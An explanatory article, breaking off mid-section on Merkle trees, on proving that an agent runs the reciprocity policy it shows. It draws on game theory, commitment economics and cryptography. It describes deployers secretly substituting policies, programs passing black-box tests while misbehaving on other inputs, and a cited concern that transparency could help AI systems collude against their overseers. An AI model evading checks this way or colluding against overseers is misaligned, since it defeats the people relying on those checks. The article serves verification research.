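# Proving that the reciprocity policy an agent shows is the one it runs

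## Showing a reciprocity rule and running it are different things

A reciprocity policy is a rule for deciding whether to cooperate with another party based on what that party has done before. Software agents that trade, bargain or share a resource can follow such rules, and an agent's operator can let others read the rule itself, which people can't do with the rules in their own heads. The deployer is the party that shares the rule and controls the machine the agent runs on. The partner is the party that reads the rule and decides whether to rely on it.

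The shown policy is the one the partner reads, and the running policy is the one that determines the agent's moves. Because the deployer controls the machine, it can run a policy other than the one shown, which is called substitution. The partner usually cannot observe this happening, because it sees only the agent's moves, and many different rules produce the same moves for a long time.

Work on proving that an agent runs the rule it shows draws on game theory, which explains why it is worth having a rule that others believe, and on cryptography and hardware security, which offer ways to establish facts about a computer that someone else owns.

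### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard setting for studying reciprocity is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, at the same time, to cooperate or to defect. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) uses these numbers in a tournament among 176 strategies, and *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls them the "classical parameters". A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Two self-interested players who meet once therefore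 both defect and get 1 each, although they could have got 3 each by cooperating. When the game repeats, steady cooperation also beats taking turns at exploiting each other, because it gives each player 6 over two rounds rather than 5.

Neither player lacks information about the game, so more conversation does not help, but a binding rule would. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that the dilemma would disappear if one player could commit to cooperating if and only if the other does. The other player would then get 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. But if the rule is fake, the partner cooperates and gets 0, less than the 1 it would have got by defecting, while the deployer gets 5.

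### Hand-written and learned policies

When the same players meet repeatedly, a policy can base each move on the history of past moves. The best-known engineered example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) represents any policy that remembers one round as five probabilities of cooperating: one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. Tit-for-tat is fully described by a probability of 1 for the opening move, 1 after mutual cooperation, 0 after it cooperated and the partner defected, 1 after it defected and the partner cooperated, and 0 after mutual defection.

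Repetition gives the partner some protection, because the partner can punish a defection in later rounds, but it can't punish one in the last round. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each. Suppose the deployer runs a policy that matches tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, after which the relationship ends. The deployer then earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 and the partner earns 27, and the partner can't tell the two policies apart from the first nine rounds.

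A learned policy comes from training, and nobody writes down its rule. Among other strategies, Harper and colleagues trained a very small neural network on the payoffs above. It takes 17 inputs (the opponent's first two moves, each side's last two moves, running totals and the round number) and outputs a move. In each of 500 generations, an evolutionary algorithm randomly altered a population of 40 candidates and kept the best 10 for the next. A network with a hidden layer of just five nodes, and about ninety connection weights, played well. Strategies trained this way were generally cooperative and did not defect first, and the best of them retaliated quickly.

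In a more recent example, the agent uses the entire history of play. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of everything it has seen, on 100-round games with smaller payoffs ranked in the same order. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly drawn five-number policy, without being told which. The learners came to cooperate with each other, but they fell into mutual defection when the researchers removed the random opponents or told each agent whom it was facing. So the reciprocity came from the training mix, and no line of code specifies it.

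Foerster and colleagues describe an earlier hybrid approach by Lerer and Peysakhovich that trains one cooperative policy and one defecting policy, then switches between them using a hand-coded rule similar to tit-for-tat.

### What inspection consists of

Inspecting tit-for-tat means reading a few lines of code, or five numbers. Some learned policies are almost as easy to inspect. Su and colleagues trained an agent whose policy is a table covering the last two rounds, and they could summarise it in three rules: forgive a defection in the opening round, offer cooperation after two rounds of mutual defection, and otherwise copy the opponent. There are only sixteen possible two-round histories, so a partner could check every one.

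The recurrent network, by contrast, has 128 hidden units and 3 × 128 × 128 = 49,152 weights in its internal loop alone, and no single weight means "retaliate". In practice the partner has to run its copy on histories it makes up and record the replies, much as Harper and colleagues plotted how often their best strategies cooperated in each round against each opponent. The partner can only test a sample, because each round has four possible outcomes and there are already more than a million possible histories after ten rounds.

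*Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) describes a trained strategy with behaviour that a sample might miss. The strategy opened with cooperate, cooperate, defect, and then cooperated with opponents that played the same opening, a handshake nobody had programmed. Of the other strategies in a study of 164, only one ever reached cooperation with it, after about 20 rounds. Verification does not fix such an oversight, because a proof that the inspected policy is running holds even if the policy includes behaviour the inspection missed.

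### The program and the button

Even a perfect inspection of an agent's source code may not show what the agent will do. Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a research agenda for the non-profit Effective Altruism Foundation, gives a toy example. Two robots that can read each other's source code play a single Prisoner's Dilemma, moving simultaneously by pressing buttons. Game theorists have shown that programs that read each other can sustain cooperation even in a single round (the idea of program equilibrium). But unless someone verifies that a program's output causes the button press, the two may not match. Both programs could output "cooperate" while one robot presses "defect", getting a payoff of 5 and leaving the other with 0. Clifton calls such mismatches "credibility gaps".

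The same gap appears in a good deal of research on learning agents. Foerster and colleagues introduced a method called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. Suppose two agents' policies have parameters θ₁ and θ₂, and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) is the total reward the first agent can expect. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if the opponent's policy were fixed. A LOLA learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the learning step it expects the opponent to take next, and so it shapes what the opponent learns. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of LOLA learners ended up playing in line with tit-for-tat with probability 81%, compared with 21% for pairs of ordinary learners.

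The first agent, however, needs θ₂ to work out Δθ₂. In the main experiments it has access to the true values. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, observe that outside the laboratory such an agent would need a verifiable proof that its opponent is running the parameters it reported. They add that a trusted go-between would not solve the problem, because the go-between can take a bribe to misreport and no single agent could produce evidence of the cheating.

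The fallback is to estimate θ₂ from the opponent's observed moves, but this made LOLA agents less cooperative when Foerster and colleagues tested it in the Coin Game. In that game, two agents gather coloured coins on a grid, and taking a coin of the other's colour hurts the other. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they had the true parameters, compared with about 60% when they used estimates. Collecting indiscriminately would give roughly 50%. The experiment measured the effect of having no report, but it included no false reports, so it doesn't show what effect one would have. A false report could well be worse than none, since an estimate is at least based on the policy the opponent is running.

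### Five links between the shown policy and the moves

The partner gets the reciprocity rule it was shown only if five conditions hold, so a deployer can cheat by breaking any one of them.

1. The artefact is the same. The file that the partner inspected has to be, bit for bit, the file that the deployer puts to use. Small edits are enough to matter: lower tit-for-tat's probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation from 1 to 0.95, and the agent will defect on a loyal partner about once in twenty rounds, which the partner may put down to error. (Identity of the file is a stricter demand than identity of behaviour. One can reorder the units inside a neural network, for instance, and get different parameters that play the same.)

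2. The machine has actually loaded it. A deployer can keep the right file on disk, produce it whenever anyone asks, and start the agent from a different one.

3. The loaded policy actually computes the moves. The genuine network might sit in memory, and even run every round, while a second program picks the moves and throws the network's answers away. It also matters what counts as the policy. In one version of the agent that Weis and colleagues trained, the network simulates play fifteen rounds ahead, and a separate procedure then shifts the choice towards moves that score well. A partner who verified only the weights would have verified part of the policy.

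4. It works on the true history and has sole control of the action. Tell an honest copy of tit-for-tat that the partner defected last round, and it will defect, exactly as its code requires. Sun and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from the credibility of a commitment: the inputs may fail to reflect the true state of the world. At the other end is Clifton's button. If anything else can press it, the policy's output is only a suggestion.

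5. All of this holds for as long as the relationship lasts. A proof from the first round does not cover the fiftieth, by which time the deployer may have installed an update or switched the agent off. Agents that go on learning make this harder still, because their policy changes by design. LOLA agents, for example, keep their parameters constant within an episode of play and revise them between episodes, so a partner would want fresh proof after each revision.

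The available tools cover some of these links better than others. A cryptographic commitment, a short value that fixes a file without revealing it, lets others check that an artefact is the one originally committed to. Trusted hardware can report which program a processor loaded, and a zero-knowledge proof can show that a given output came from a given model without disclosing the model. Neither can by itself show whether the history is true or how the button is wired.

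### Hashes, signatures and nonces

Nearly all of these tools rest on the same few pieces of cryptography.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a fixed-length string called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same digest, changing a single bit gives one that looks unrelated, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same digest. A partner that keeps the digest of the policy it inspected can therefore check later whether another file is identical, without storing the original.

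To sign a message digitally, the signer uses a private key, which they keep secret, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the message and that no one has altered it since. The signature does not show that the message is true. A deployer can sign "I am running tit-for-tat" whether or not it is, so it matters a great deal whether the private key is held by the deployer or by a chip that the deployer cannot instruct.

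A nonce is a number used only once. Without one, a deployer could record an accurate reply, swap the policy, and replay the recording whenever the partner asks. To prevent this, the partner sends a fresh random number with each question and accepts only a signed reply that contains it.

Together, these let a partner ask for a signed message containing the policy's digest and the nonce, and be confident that the key holder produced it after the partner asked. But a deployer that holds the key can still sign the digest of tit-for-tat while a different program makes the agent's choices.

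## When a shown rule counts as a credible commitment

A signature on the digest of tit-for-tat records the deployer's claim that its agent runs that policy. Whether the partner should act on the claim depends on what the deployer can still do afterward and what it would gain by doing it. Economists studied this question long before software agents existed, mostly by looking at firms that try to convince rivals how much they will produce and negotiators who send someone else to bargain for them.

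### Commitments, announcements and reputations

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling showed how a party can gain by giving up some of its options. A party makes a strategic commitment by giving up the ability to act otherwise, or by accepting a penalty for doing so, in order to change how others behave. Huck and Müller's *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998) credits Schelling with two conditions for this to work. The commitment must be irreversible, and the party making it must communicate it reliably to the other side. A commitment is credible when the partner has good reason to believe the deployer will carry it out. Showing a policy helps a little with communication but doesn't make the commitment irreversible, because the deployer can load a different file a minute later.

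By itself, a shown policy is only an announcement. Game theorists call an announcement cheap talk if it binds nobody and making it doesn't directly change anyone's payoff. Cheap talk can be useful between parties who want the same thing, such as two drivers deciding which side of the road to take. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the deployer wants the partner to cooperate whether or not it plans to cooperate itself. An honest deployer that wins the partner's trust gets 3 instead of 1, and a cheating one gets 5 instead of 1. Both will therefore make the same announcement, and the partner learns nothing from it. Publishing the full source code adds detail but doesn't change this.

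The deployer can also stay free to cheat but post a deposit that it loses if it is caught. Cheating a trusting partner earns an extra 2 points, so a deposit of more than 2 is enough if cheating is certain to be caught. If an audit after the move would expose the cheating only one time in ten, the deposit has to exceed 20. Ordinary business contracts work in a similar way. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* treats legal contracts as conditional commitments, in which each side's promise to honour the contract depends on the other's. It gives sellers' promises to match a competitor's price as another example.

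Reputation also leaves the deployer free to cheat, but the penalty is lost future business. This deters cheating only while the deployer expects enough of that business and other people would find out about the cheating.

### Program equilibrium

Moshe Tennenholtz's idea of program equilibrium, from 2004, shows what a fully credible shown rule could achieve. Instead of choosing moves, the players submit computer programs to a shared machine, and each program can read the other's source code before it picks a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. (It is a Nash equilibrium, the standard name for a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice, applied to the choice of programs.)

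The simplest example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets 1 at most. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable even though the players meet only once.

In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, a Carnegie Mellon University researcher, tells Filan that this same program appeared independently in several early papers. He also points out that it is brittle, because one extra space in one player's file is enough to turn cooperation into defection.

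Later programs respond to what the other program does. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Earlier researchers showed that two copies cooperate with each other when the length limit is large enough, even though each copy's cooperation depends on a proof about the other's. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that uses simulation instead. It cooperates unconditionally a small share of the time, which stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. Otherwise, it simulates what the opponent would do against it and copies that. The result is close to tit-for-tat, but it works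 in a one-round game.

All of this assumes that the program a player reads is the program that runs. Tennenholtz's shared machine guarantees this. Without that guarantee, the players face the credibility gap that Clifton described. Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that uses an AI system to decide its donations and tells others, "this is the source code that I'm using". The theory describes what can happen once that statement is known to be true, but not how to establish that it is true.

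An agent can misread its opponent's code even when that code is guaranteed to be what runs. Oesterheld recalls a tournament from around 2014 in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. He remembers that the winner contained the right words but defected anyway.

### How much belief, and how much detection

Suppose the partner moves first, as a supplier does when it ships goods before being paid. The deployer has shown the policy "cooperate if the partner cooperated, otherwise defect", but it may have replaced it with one that always defects. The payoffs are the same as before.

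If the partner defects, both policies defect and the partner gets 1. If it cooperates, it gets 3 from the shown policy and 0 from the substitute. Let p be the partner's probability that the shown policy is running. Cooperating is worth 3p on average, which is at least the 1 from defecting when p is at least 1/3, so the partner should cooperate in that case. The threshold is low because the partner risks losing 1 point to gain 2.

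Even a modest check can get a sceptical partner to that level. Suppose honest deployers always pass the check and it catches nine substitutions out of ten. If the partner initially believes that only 1 deployer in 21 is honest, a pass raises that probability to 1/3, because for every honest deployer that passes, two of the twenty cheats also pass on average.

Let d be the probability that the partner detects a substituted policy before moving. If so, the partner defects and the deployer gets 1. Otherwise, the deployer gets 5. Substitution therefore yields 5 − 4d on average, compared with 3 for honesty, so the deployer gains nothing by substituting when d is at least 1/2.

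A check can also wrongly fail an honest deployer. If this happens with probability f, and the partner then defects, the honest deployer's expected payoff falls to 3 − 2f. The detection rate then has to be at least 1/2 + f/2. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the partner must catch at least 55% of substitutions.

The partner should care about both thresholds. If the check catches less than half of all substitutions, a self-interested deployer will prefer to cheat, and a partner who realises this has little reason to hold a belief of 1/3. Both thresholds depend on the payoffs. If T is the payoff from betraying a cooperator, R from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection and S from being betrayed, the partner needs a belief of at least (P − S)/(R − S), and a check without false alarms has to catch substitution with probability at least (T − R)/(T − P). Raising T from 5 to 21 would raise the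 required detection rate from 1/2 to 9/10.

### When checking costs something

So far the partner could check the policy without giving up any points. Suppose instead that it can learn for certain which policy is running by giving up c points.

It is no longer stable for the deployer to always be honest. If the partner were sure of the deployer's honesty, it would save money by cooperating without checking, and then the deployer would do better to cheat. A mixture can be stable, in which the deployer sometimes cheats and the partner sometimes checks, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between its options.

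Let s be the probability that the deployer substitutes a different policy for the one it shows. A partner who cooperates without checking has an expected payoff of 3(1 − s). One who checks gets 3 if the deployer is honest and 1 if it isn't, minus the cost c of checking, for an expected payoff of 3(1 − s) + s − c. The two are equal when s = c. Now let x be the probability that the partner checks. An honest deployer gets 3 either way, while one that substitutes expects 5 − 4x, and these are equal when x = 1/2. So in this equilibrium the deployer substitutes with probability c, and the partner checks half the time.

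The equilibrium requires c to be below 2/3, because otherwise the partner would rather defect than cooperate without checking. When c is 0.05, one deployer in twenty substitutes, and half of those go undetected. The deployer still averages 3, as much as it would with a perfect free check, while the partner averages 3 − 3c, or 2.85. The partner therefore bears the whole loss, more of which comes from substitution than from checking. The cost of checking, not the size of the temptation, determines how often deployers substitute. A bigger temptation makes the partner check more often.

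There is also a worse equilibrium, in which the partner expects substitution and defects without checking. An honest deployer then gets 1, the same as a cheating one, so neither honesty nor checking brings any gain. This no-trust outcome is possible whenever checking lowers the partner's payoff at all, so the partner may not use a check even when one is available.

Felix Vardy found the same pattern in a class of games that economists use to study firms. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, review his 2004 analysis, which found that any observation cost destroys the value of commitment in equilibria without randomising, but that a mixed equilibrium preserves it fully if the cost is low enough. But Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found that in many standard games, a small observation cost makes the equilibrium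 payoffs the same as if nobody could observe the first mover. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer trace the difference to the choices available. When the first mover picks from a continuous range, such as any quantity of output, the mixed equilibrium that preserves the value of commitment can disappear.

Reciprocity policies can also vary continuously, since a deployer can lower its probability of cooperating by any amount. The two-policy calculation may therefore be too optimistic, although Morgan and Vardy's examples are markets and may not apply to reciprocity. They also found that commitment regains its value if players are only approximately rational and make occasional mistakes. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that in an earlier laboratory experiment by Morgan and Vardy, commitment kept its value when observation cost little and lost it when observation cost a lot.

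### Commitments that nobody can see

A deployer that sends an agent into a game resembles a company that hires a negotiator and gives them instructions. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether such instructions can work as a commitment when the other side can't see the contract. He concluded that they can't change the Nash equilibrium outcomes, provided everyone knows that an ordinary contract could motivate the negotiator properly and that employer and negotiator have the same preferences over income and effort. The intuition is that the employer can secretly write whatever contract is best against the rival's behaviour. The rival expects this, so the possible equilibrium outcomes are the same as if the employer negotiated directly.

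Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, replied that Katz's result does not cover many games played in stages. In their example, the first player proposes a split of 6 dollars, keeping either 5 or 1 and offering the second player the rest. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Playing for itself, the second player would accept even 1 dollar, since that is better than nothing, so the first player offers 1 dollar.

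Suppose the second player can hire an agent for a modest fee. A tough contract rewards the agent for refusing the low offer and accepting the high one, and a weak contract rewards it for accepting either. The first player can see the agent but not its contract, and will make the low offer only if they think the contract is weak with probability at least 1/5. But a second player who wanted a weak agent could have saved the fee by playing in person. The agent's presence therefore suggests a tough contract, and the first player should make the high offer. Koçkesen and Ok assume that the second player can't renegotiate the contract once the game has started.

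The same reasoning does not let a visible expense stand in for proof that an agent runs the reciprocity policy it shows. Koçkesen and Ok's main result applies when the original game already has a Nash equilibrium outcome that is better for the hiring player than what it would otherwise get. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* extends the analysis to games in which both sides can hire agents, and it too supports outcomes that were already Nash equilibria of the original game. The single-round Prisoner's Dilemma has only one such outcome, mutual defection, whether the players move at the same time or the partner moves first.

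The tough contract is a threat, and if the first player believes it, nobody has to carry it out. Reciprocity, however, includes a promise to cooperate after the partner has cooperated, and the deployer gives up 2 points each time it keeps that promise. Visibly giving up points doesn't distinguish honest deployers from cheats either, because an honest deployer would give up at most 2 points to win the partner's trust, while a cheat would give up as many as 4.

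### Slightly unreliable checks

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, studied commitments that the other side observes imperfectly. He started from a standard model of two firms, in which the firm that sets its output first can choose a large quantity and so lead its rival to produce less. He found that even slight noise in what the rival observes eliminates the first mover's advantage.

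The same argument applies to a check on a policy. Suppose the check is wrong 1% of the time, for honest and substituted policies alike, and the partner is certain that the deployer is honest. If the check reports a substitution, the partner must conclude that the check is wrong, and it cooperates anyway. The deployer can then substitute another policy without losing the partner's cooperation, so there can't be an equilibrium in which the deployer is certain to be honest. If neither side randomises, the only equilibrium outcome is mutual defection.

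The thresholds above therefore hold only if the partner acts on an alarm. Even a test that catches 99% of substitutions won't deter an agent whose partner explains every alarm away.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out randomised strategies. His game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the full-commitment outcome when the noise is small. The policy check has one as well. The partner cooperates after every pass, and after an alarm it is indifferent if it thinks the deployer is still honest with probability 1/3. With 1% errors, this happens when about 2% of deployers substitute. To keep deployers indifferent in turn, the partner has to defect after about 51% of alarms. The deployer then averages 2.99 and the partner 2.94, so a slightly unreliable check loses very little.

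Theorists disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens combined two existing theories of how players settle on one equilibrium among several, and found that the combination selects the one that preserves commitment. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer cite a later study by Oechssler and Schlag, who found that almost all of the learning and evolutionary processes they examined led to the outcome without commitment.

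Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's explanation is that commitment survives if the second mover has a reason to check what the first mover did. A signal about that move is useless to someone already sure of it, but any real doubt makes it worth having, and they argue that some doubt is nearly always present in practice. An earlier result by Maggi, which they discuss, supports this by showing that commitment can regain its value, even without randomising, if the first mover has private information that affects its choice. Suppose slightly more than 2% of deployers will always cheat, out of malice or carelessness. An alarm from the 1% check is then more than twice as likely to come from a cheat as from an honest deployer, so the partner is right to defect after it, and the remaining deployers do best to stay honest every time.

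Bagwell's argument also depends on false alarms. If an honest deployer can never fail the check, a failure is conclusive evidence of substitution and the partner will act on it. Always being honest is then stable, even if the check misses almost half of all substitutions. Avoiding false alarms therefore matters more here than catching every substitution, which is a problem for checks that also fail when a machine crashes or a message gets lost.

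### A laboratory test

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction with students at Humboldt University in Berlin in early 1998. Each first mover chose between a committing move, which paid off if the second mover gave way, and the ordinary move, which both players would make without commitment. If both made the ordinary move, the first mover earned 3.20 German marks and the second 4.80. If the first mover committed and the second gave way, they earned 4.80 and 2.40. A first mover whose opponent gave way could earn 6.40 by secretly making the ordinary move, like a deployer that substitutes another policy after winning the partner's trust.

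The second mover received a signal of the first mover's choice, and the signal was correct 100%, 99% or 90% of the time. Students drew numbered chips from an urn to produce the noise, and the experimenters wrote the signal on a sealed envelope that contained the true choice. Students kept the same role throughout and never met the same opponent twice. The first three sessions had 40 students each and lasted five rounds, and another session with 22 students lasted ten.

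| Signal accuracy | Rounds | Committed in first round | Committed in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99% | 5 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90% | 5 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 90% | 10 | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Bagwell's result fits the beginning of the 90% sessions fairly well, when most first movers didn't commit. It doesn't fit what happened once they had some experience. Second movers should have ignored the signal and always made the ordinary move, but after a signal of commitment they did so in only 16 of 212 cases. They treated the signal as if it were the action itself, and the first movers learned that committing worked. (Huck and Müller suspect that commitment fell off slightly in the noiseless session because the students were bored.)

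The result is encouraging for imperfect checks, though it comes from 142 students playing a simple game for small sums. It also depended on the second movers trusting the signal. A software partner might reason further than the students did and stop trusting it, which is Bagwell's trap. Its designer could prevent this by having it defect after every alarm, but the deployer would then have to believe that the partner runs that rule.

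### How transparent a program has to be

Duclaux and colleagues modeled the many cases between a program that everyone can read and one that nobody can see. In their version of the program game, a program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief is a list of possible opponents with a probability for each. A rule called a transparency map determines which belief each real program produces. These maps range from one where the belief identifies the opponent exactly to one where every program produces the same belief, which returns the players to the ordinary game.

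In the model, substitution is defined precisely through undetectable deviations. A player has these if, for any program it submits, any belief that program receives and any move the player wants, another program would look the same to the opponent and play that move. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the only outcomes of program equilibria without randomising are the pure Nash equilibria of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Even a lot of information about a program is therefore worthless if none of it constrains what the program does in the actual game. They give the example of black-box testing, where a player who knows the test inputs can behave well on those and do as it likes on all others.

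They then measured how much transparency cooperation needs, using eight simple programs that included "always cooperate", "always defect", a version of tit-for-tat and DupocBot. The payoffs were 3 for betraying a cooperator, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection and −1 for being betrayed. They defined transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, and varied it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The signals reflected either how similarly two programs behave or how similar their code looks. Each program also had a caution level. At 0.8, it cooperated only if it assigned at least 80% probability to facing an opponent it would be willing to cooperate with.

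With full transparency, the players always cooperated in some equilibria, always defected in others, and in the one remaining equilibrium both cooperated 11 times out of 18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player used DupocBot with a probability of at least 1/9. The researchers also simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. Every population started from a random mixture of programs and ended up cooperating fully.

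Under partial transparency, cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. At a caution level of 0.8, with signals based on behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. At a caution level of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for signals based on behaviour and 0.07 for signals based on code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled without settling.

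The transparency level isn't a detection probability, so 0.48 can't be compared with the 1/2 derived above, and the exact figures are specific to these eight programs. Some figures also depend on the assumed answer to an unsolved question about the length of certain mathematical proofs. When the researchers assumed the opposite answer, high transparency still led to cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold. The harm from excessive caution seems more likely to apply elsewhere. With the payoffs in this experiment, a partner that moves first needs a belief of only 1/3 to cooperate, and one that demands 80% or 100% will turn down many arrangements that would have benefited it.

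The model also assumes that the signal depends on the program a player actually submits. If nothing connects the policy file a deployer shows to the running program, the file would add no transparency. More transparency is not always desirable, because it could help AI systems cooperate against the people overseeing them, which is Duclaux and colleagues' main concern.

### Why watching the moves is not enough

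If the two sides meet repeatedly, the partner can watch what the agent does and stop cooperating if it defects. In favourable conditions, this works without verification. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability w, and the partner answers any defection by defecting permanently. Steady cooperation earns the deployer 3/(1 − w) in total. Defecting now earns 5, then 1 in each later round, for a total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperation is at least as good if w is at least 1/2.

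This number equals the detection threshold because in both cases the deployer weighs an immediate gain of 2 against the chance of getting 1 instead of 5. Watching the moves puts the risk on the partner, because it reveals the substitution only after the partner has cooperated and got 0. A check before the move catches the substitution while the partner can still defect and get 1.

That first loss matters most when the parties have never met, because they have no record to consult. A deployer that can start new agents under new names can make every meeting a first one. Reports from other partners help only if the agent's identity is hard to change and those partners report honestly. Even then, the reports describe the policy the agent ran last time, which the deployer may have since replaced.

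A policy can also copy tit-for-tat until the last round and then profit by defecting, as the earlier ten-round example showed. Knowing that the end is coming can undermine cooperation in earlier rounds too. If both sides expect defection in round ten whatever happens, neither has anything to lose by defecting in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to round eight. Proof that the deployer's policy will reciprocate in the final round removes the partner's reason to expect the deployer to defect then. The deployer would need similar proof from the partner to be protected against the partner defecting in that round.

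Watching also works only if the partner can see the agent's moves. An agent that shares data might leave out the most valuable records, and the partner might never know, or might attribute the poor results to chance. If the partner notices each defection only with probability m, deterrence requires w to be at least 1/(1 + m). The expected length of the relationship must then be at least two rounds if the partner notices every defection, five if it notices one in four, and eleven if it notices one in ten. These figures assume that the partner never sees a defection that didn't happen. If it did, permanent punishment would harm honest deployers too.

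Finally, a record of moves contains only the agent's responses to situations that have come up. A partner who has always cooperated can't tell tit-for-tat from a policy that never forgives, because both would have made the same moves so far. Suppose a fault makes the partner defect once. If the agent plays tit-for-tat, the partner can accept one round of punishment and then return to cooperation, earning 0 + 49 × 3 = 147 over the next fifty rounds. Against the unforgiving policy, it can earn at most 50.

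## Cryptographic commitments to a policy's weights

Before anyone can prove that the shown policy is running, the deployer and the partner must agree on exactly which policy that is. They can do this with a cryptographic commitment, a short value that the deployer publishes now and can open later by revealing the data it fixes.

### Binding and hiding

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) writes a commitment as com = Commit(m; ρ), where m is the message, such as a policy file, and ρ is a fresh random number. To open the commitment, the deployer reveals m and ρ, and the partner recomputes Commit(m; ρ) and checks that it matches com. The commitment is binding if nobody can feasibly open the same com to two different messages. It is hiding if com leaks nothing about m.

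A plain digest is binding, because finding two files with the same digest is infeasible, but it may not hide much. If a five-number policy like tit-for-tat gives each probability to two decimal places, there are 101⁵ possible policies, or about 10.5 billion. A computer can hash them all and find the one that matches. To prevent this, the deployer puts a long random number r, called a salt, in front of the file m before hashing, so that anyone guessing the policy has to guess the salt too. The deployer then publishes H(r ‖ m), where ‖ means concatenation.

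*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) commits to model weights with a SHA-256 hash. Before hashing, it puts the parameters in a fixed order and rounds them to eight decimal places, so that the same model always gives the same bytes. The commitment therefore covers only the rounded weights, so the deployer should run those rather than the originals.

The commitment doesn't need to hide the file from a partner who will read it. Hiding matters when the deployer publishes the commitment to everyone but shows the file only to some partners or an auditor. Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurance company that wants customers to know it still uses the claims model an auditor approved, without showing them the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a model commitment without a random number and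 requires only that it be binding.

### A worked example

SHA-256 is too laborious to compute by hand, but a toy hash shows the procedure. The running total starts at 0. For each number in the file, the hash multiplies the total by 31, adds the number, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. The final total is the digest.

Written as percentages, tit-for-tat is the file 100, 100, 0, 100, 0. The running totals are 100, 209, 497, 552 and 163, so the deployer publishes 163. The partner receives the file, reads the policy, repeats the calculation and also gets 163. (This leaves out the salt, which the deployer would send along with the file.)

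| Policy | File | Toy digest |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 100, 100, 0, 100, 0 | 163 |
| Tit-for-tat with one changed weight | 100, 95, 0, 100, 0 | 758 |
| A policy that exploits cooperators | 100, 0, 0, 5, 18 | 163 |

The second file has a different digest, so the partner would notice the swap. The third policy opens with cooperation and then always defects after mutual cooperation, but it has the same digest as tit-for-tat. The toy hash isn't binding because it has only 997 possible outputs, so a deployer can find a match after about a thousand tries. With SHA-256, a deployer free to choose both files would need about 2¹²⁸ tries to find any matching pair by brute force.

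Even when digests are binding, the deployer can give each partner a different file with a matching digest. Publishing the digest in a public log helps prevent this. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes transparency logs, which are append-only and let readers detect tampering. But the operator can show different logs to different readers, or replay an old version. Readers can catch this by comparing what they see or by relying on independent witnesses, and some systems use trusted hardware instead.

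### Merkle trees

A partner needs the whole file to check a single digest of it. A Merkle tree removes that requirement by hashing the file in pieces and then hashing the digests in pairs until one, the root, remains.

Take a network with four layers, A, B, C and D. The deployer computes a digest for each layer, h_A to h_D, and then:

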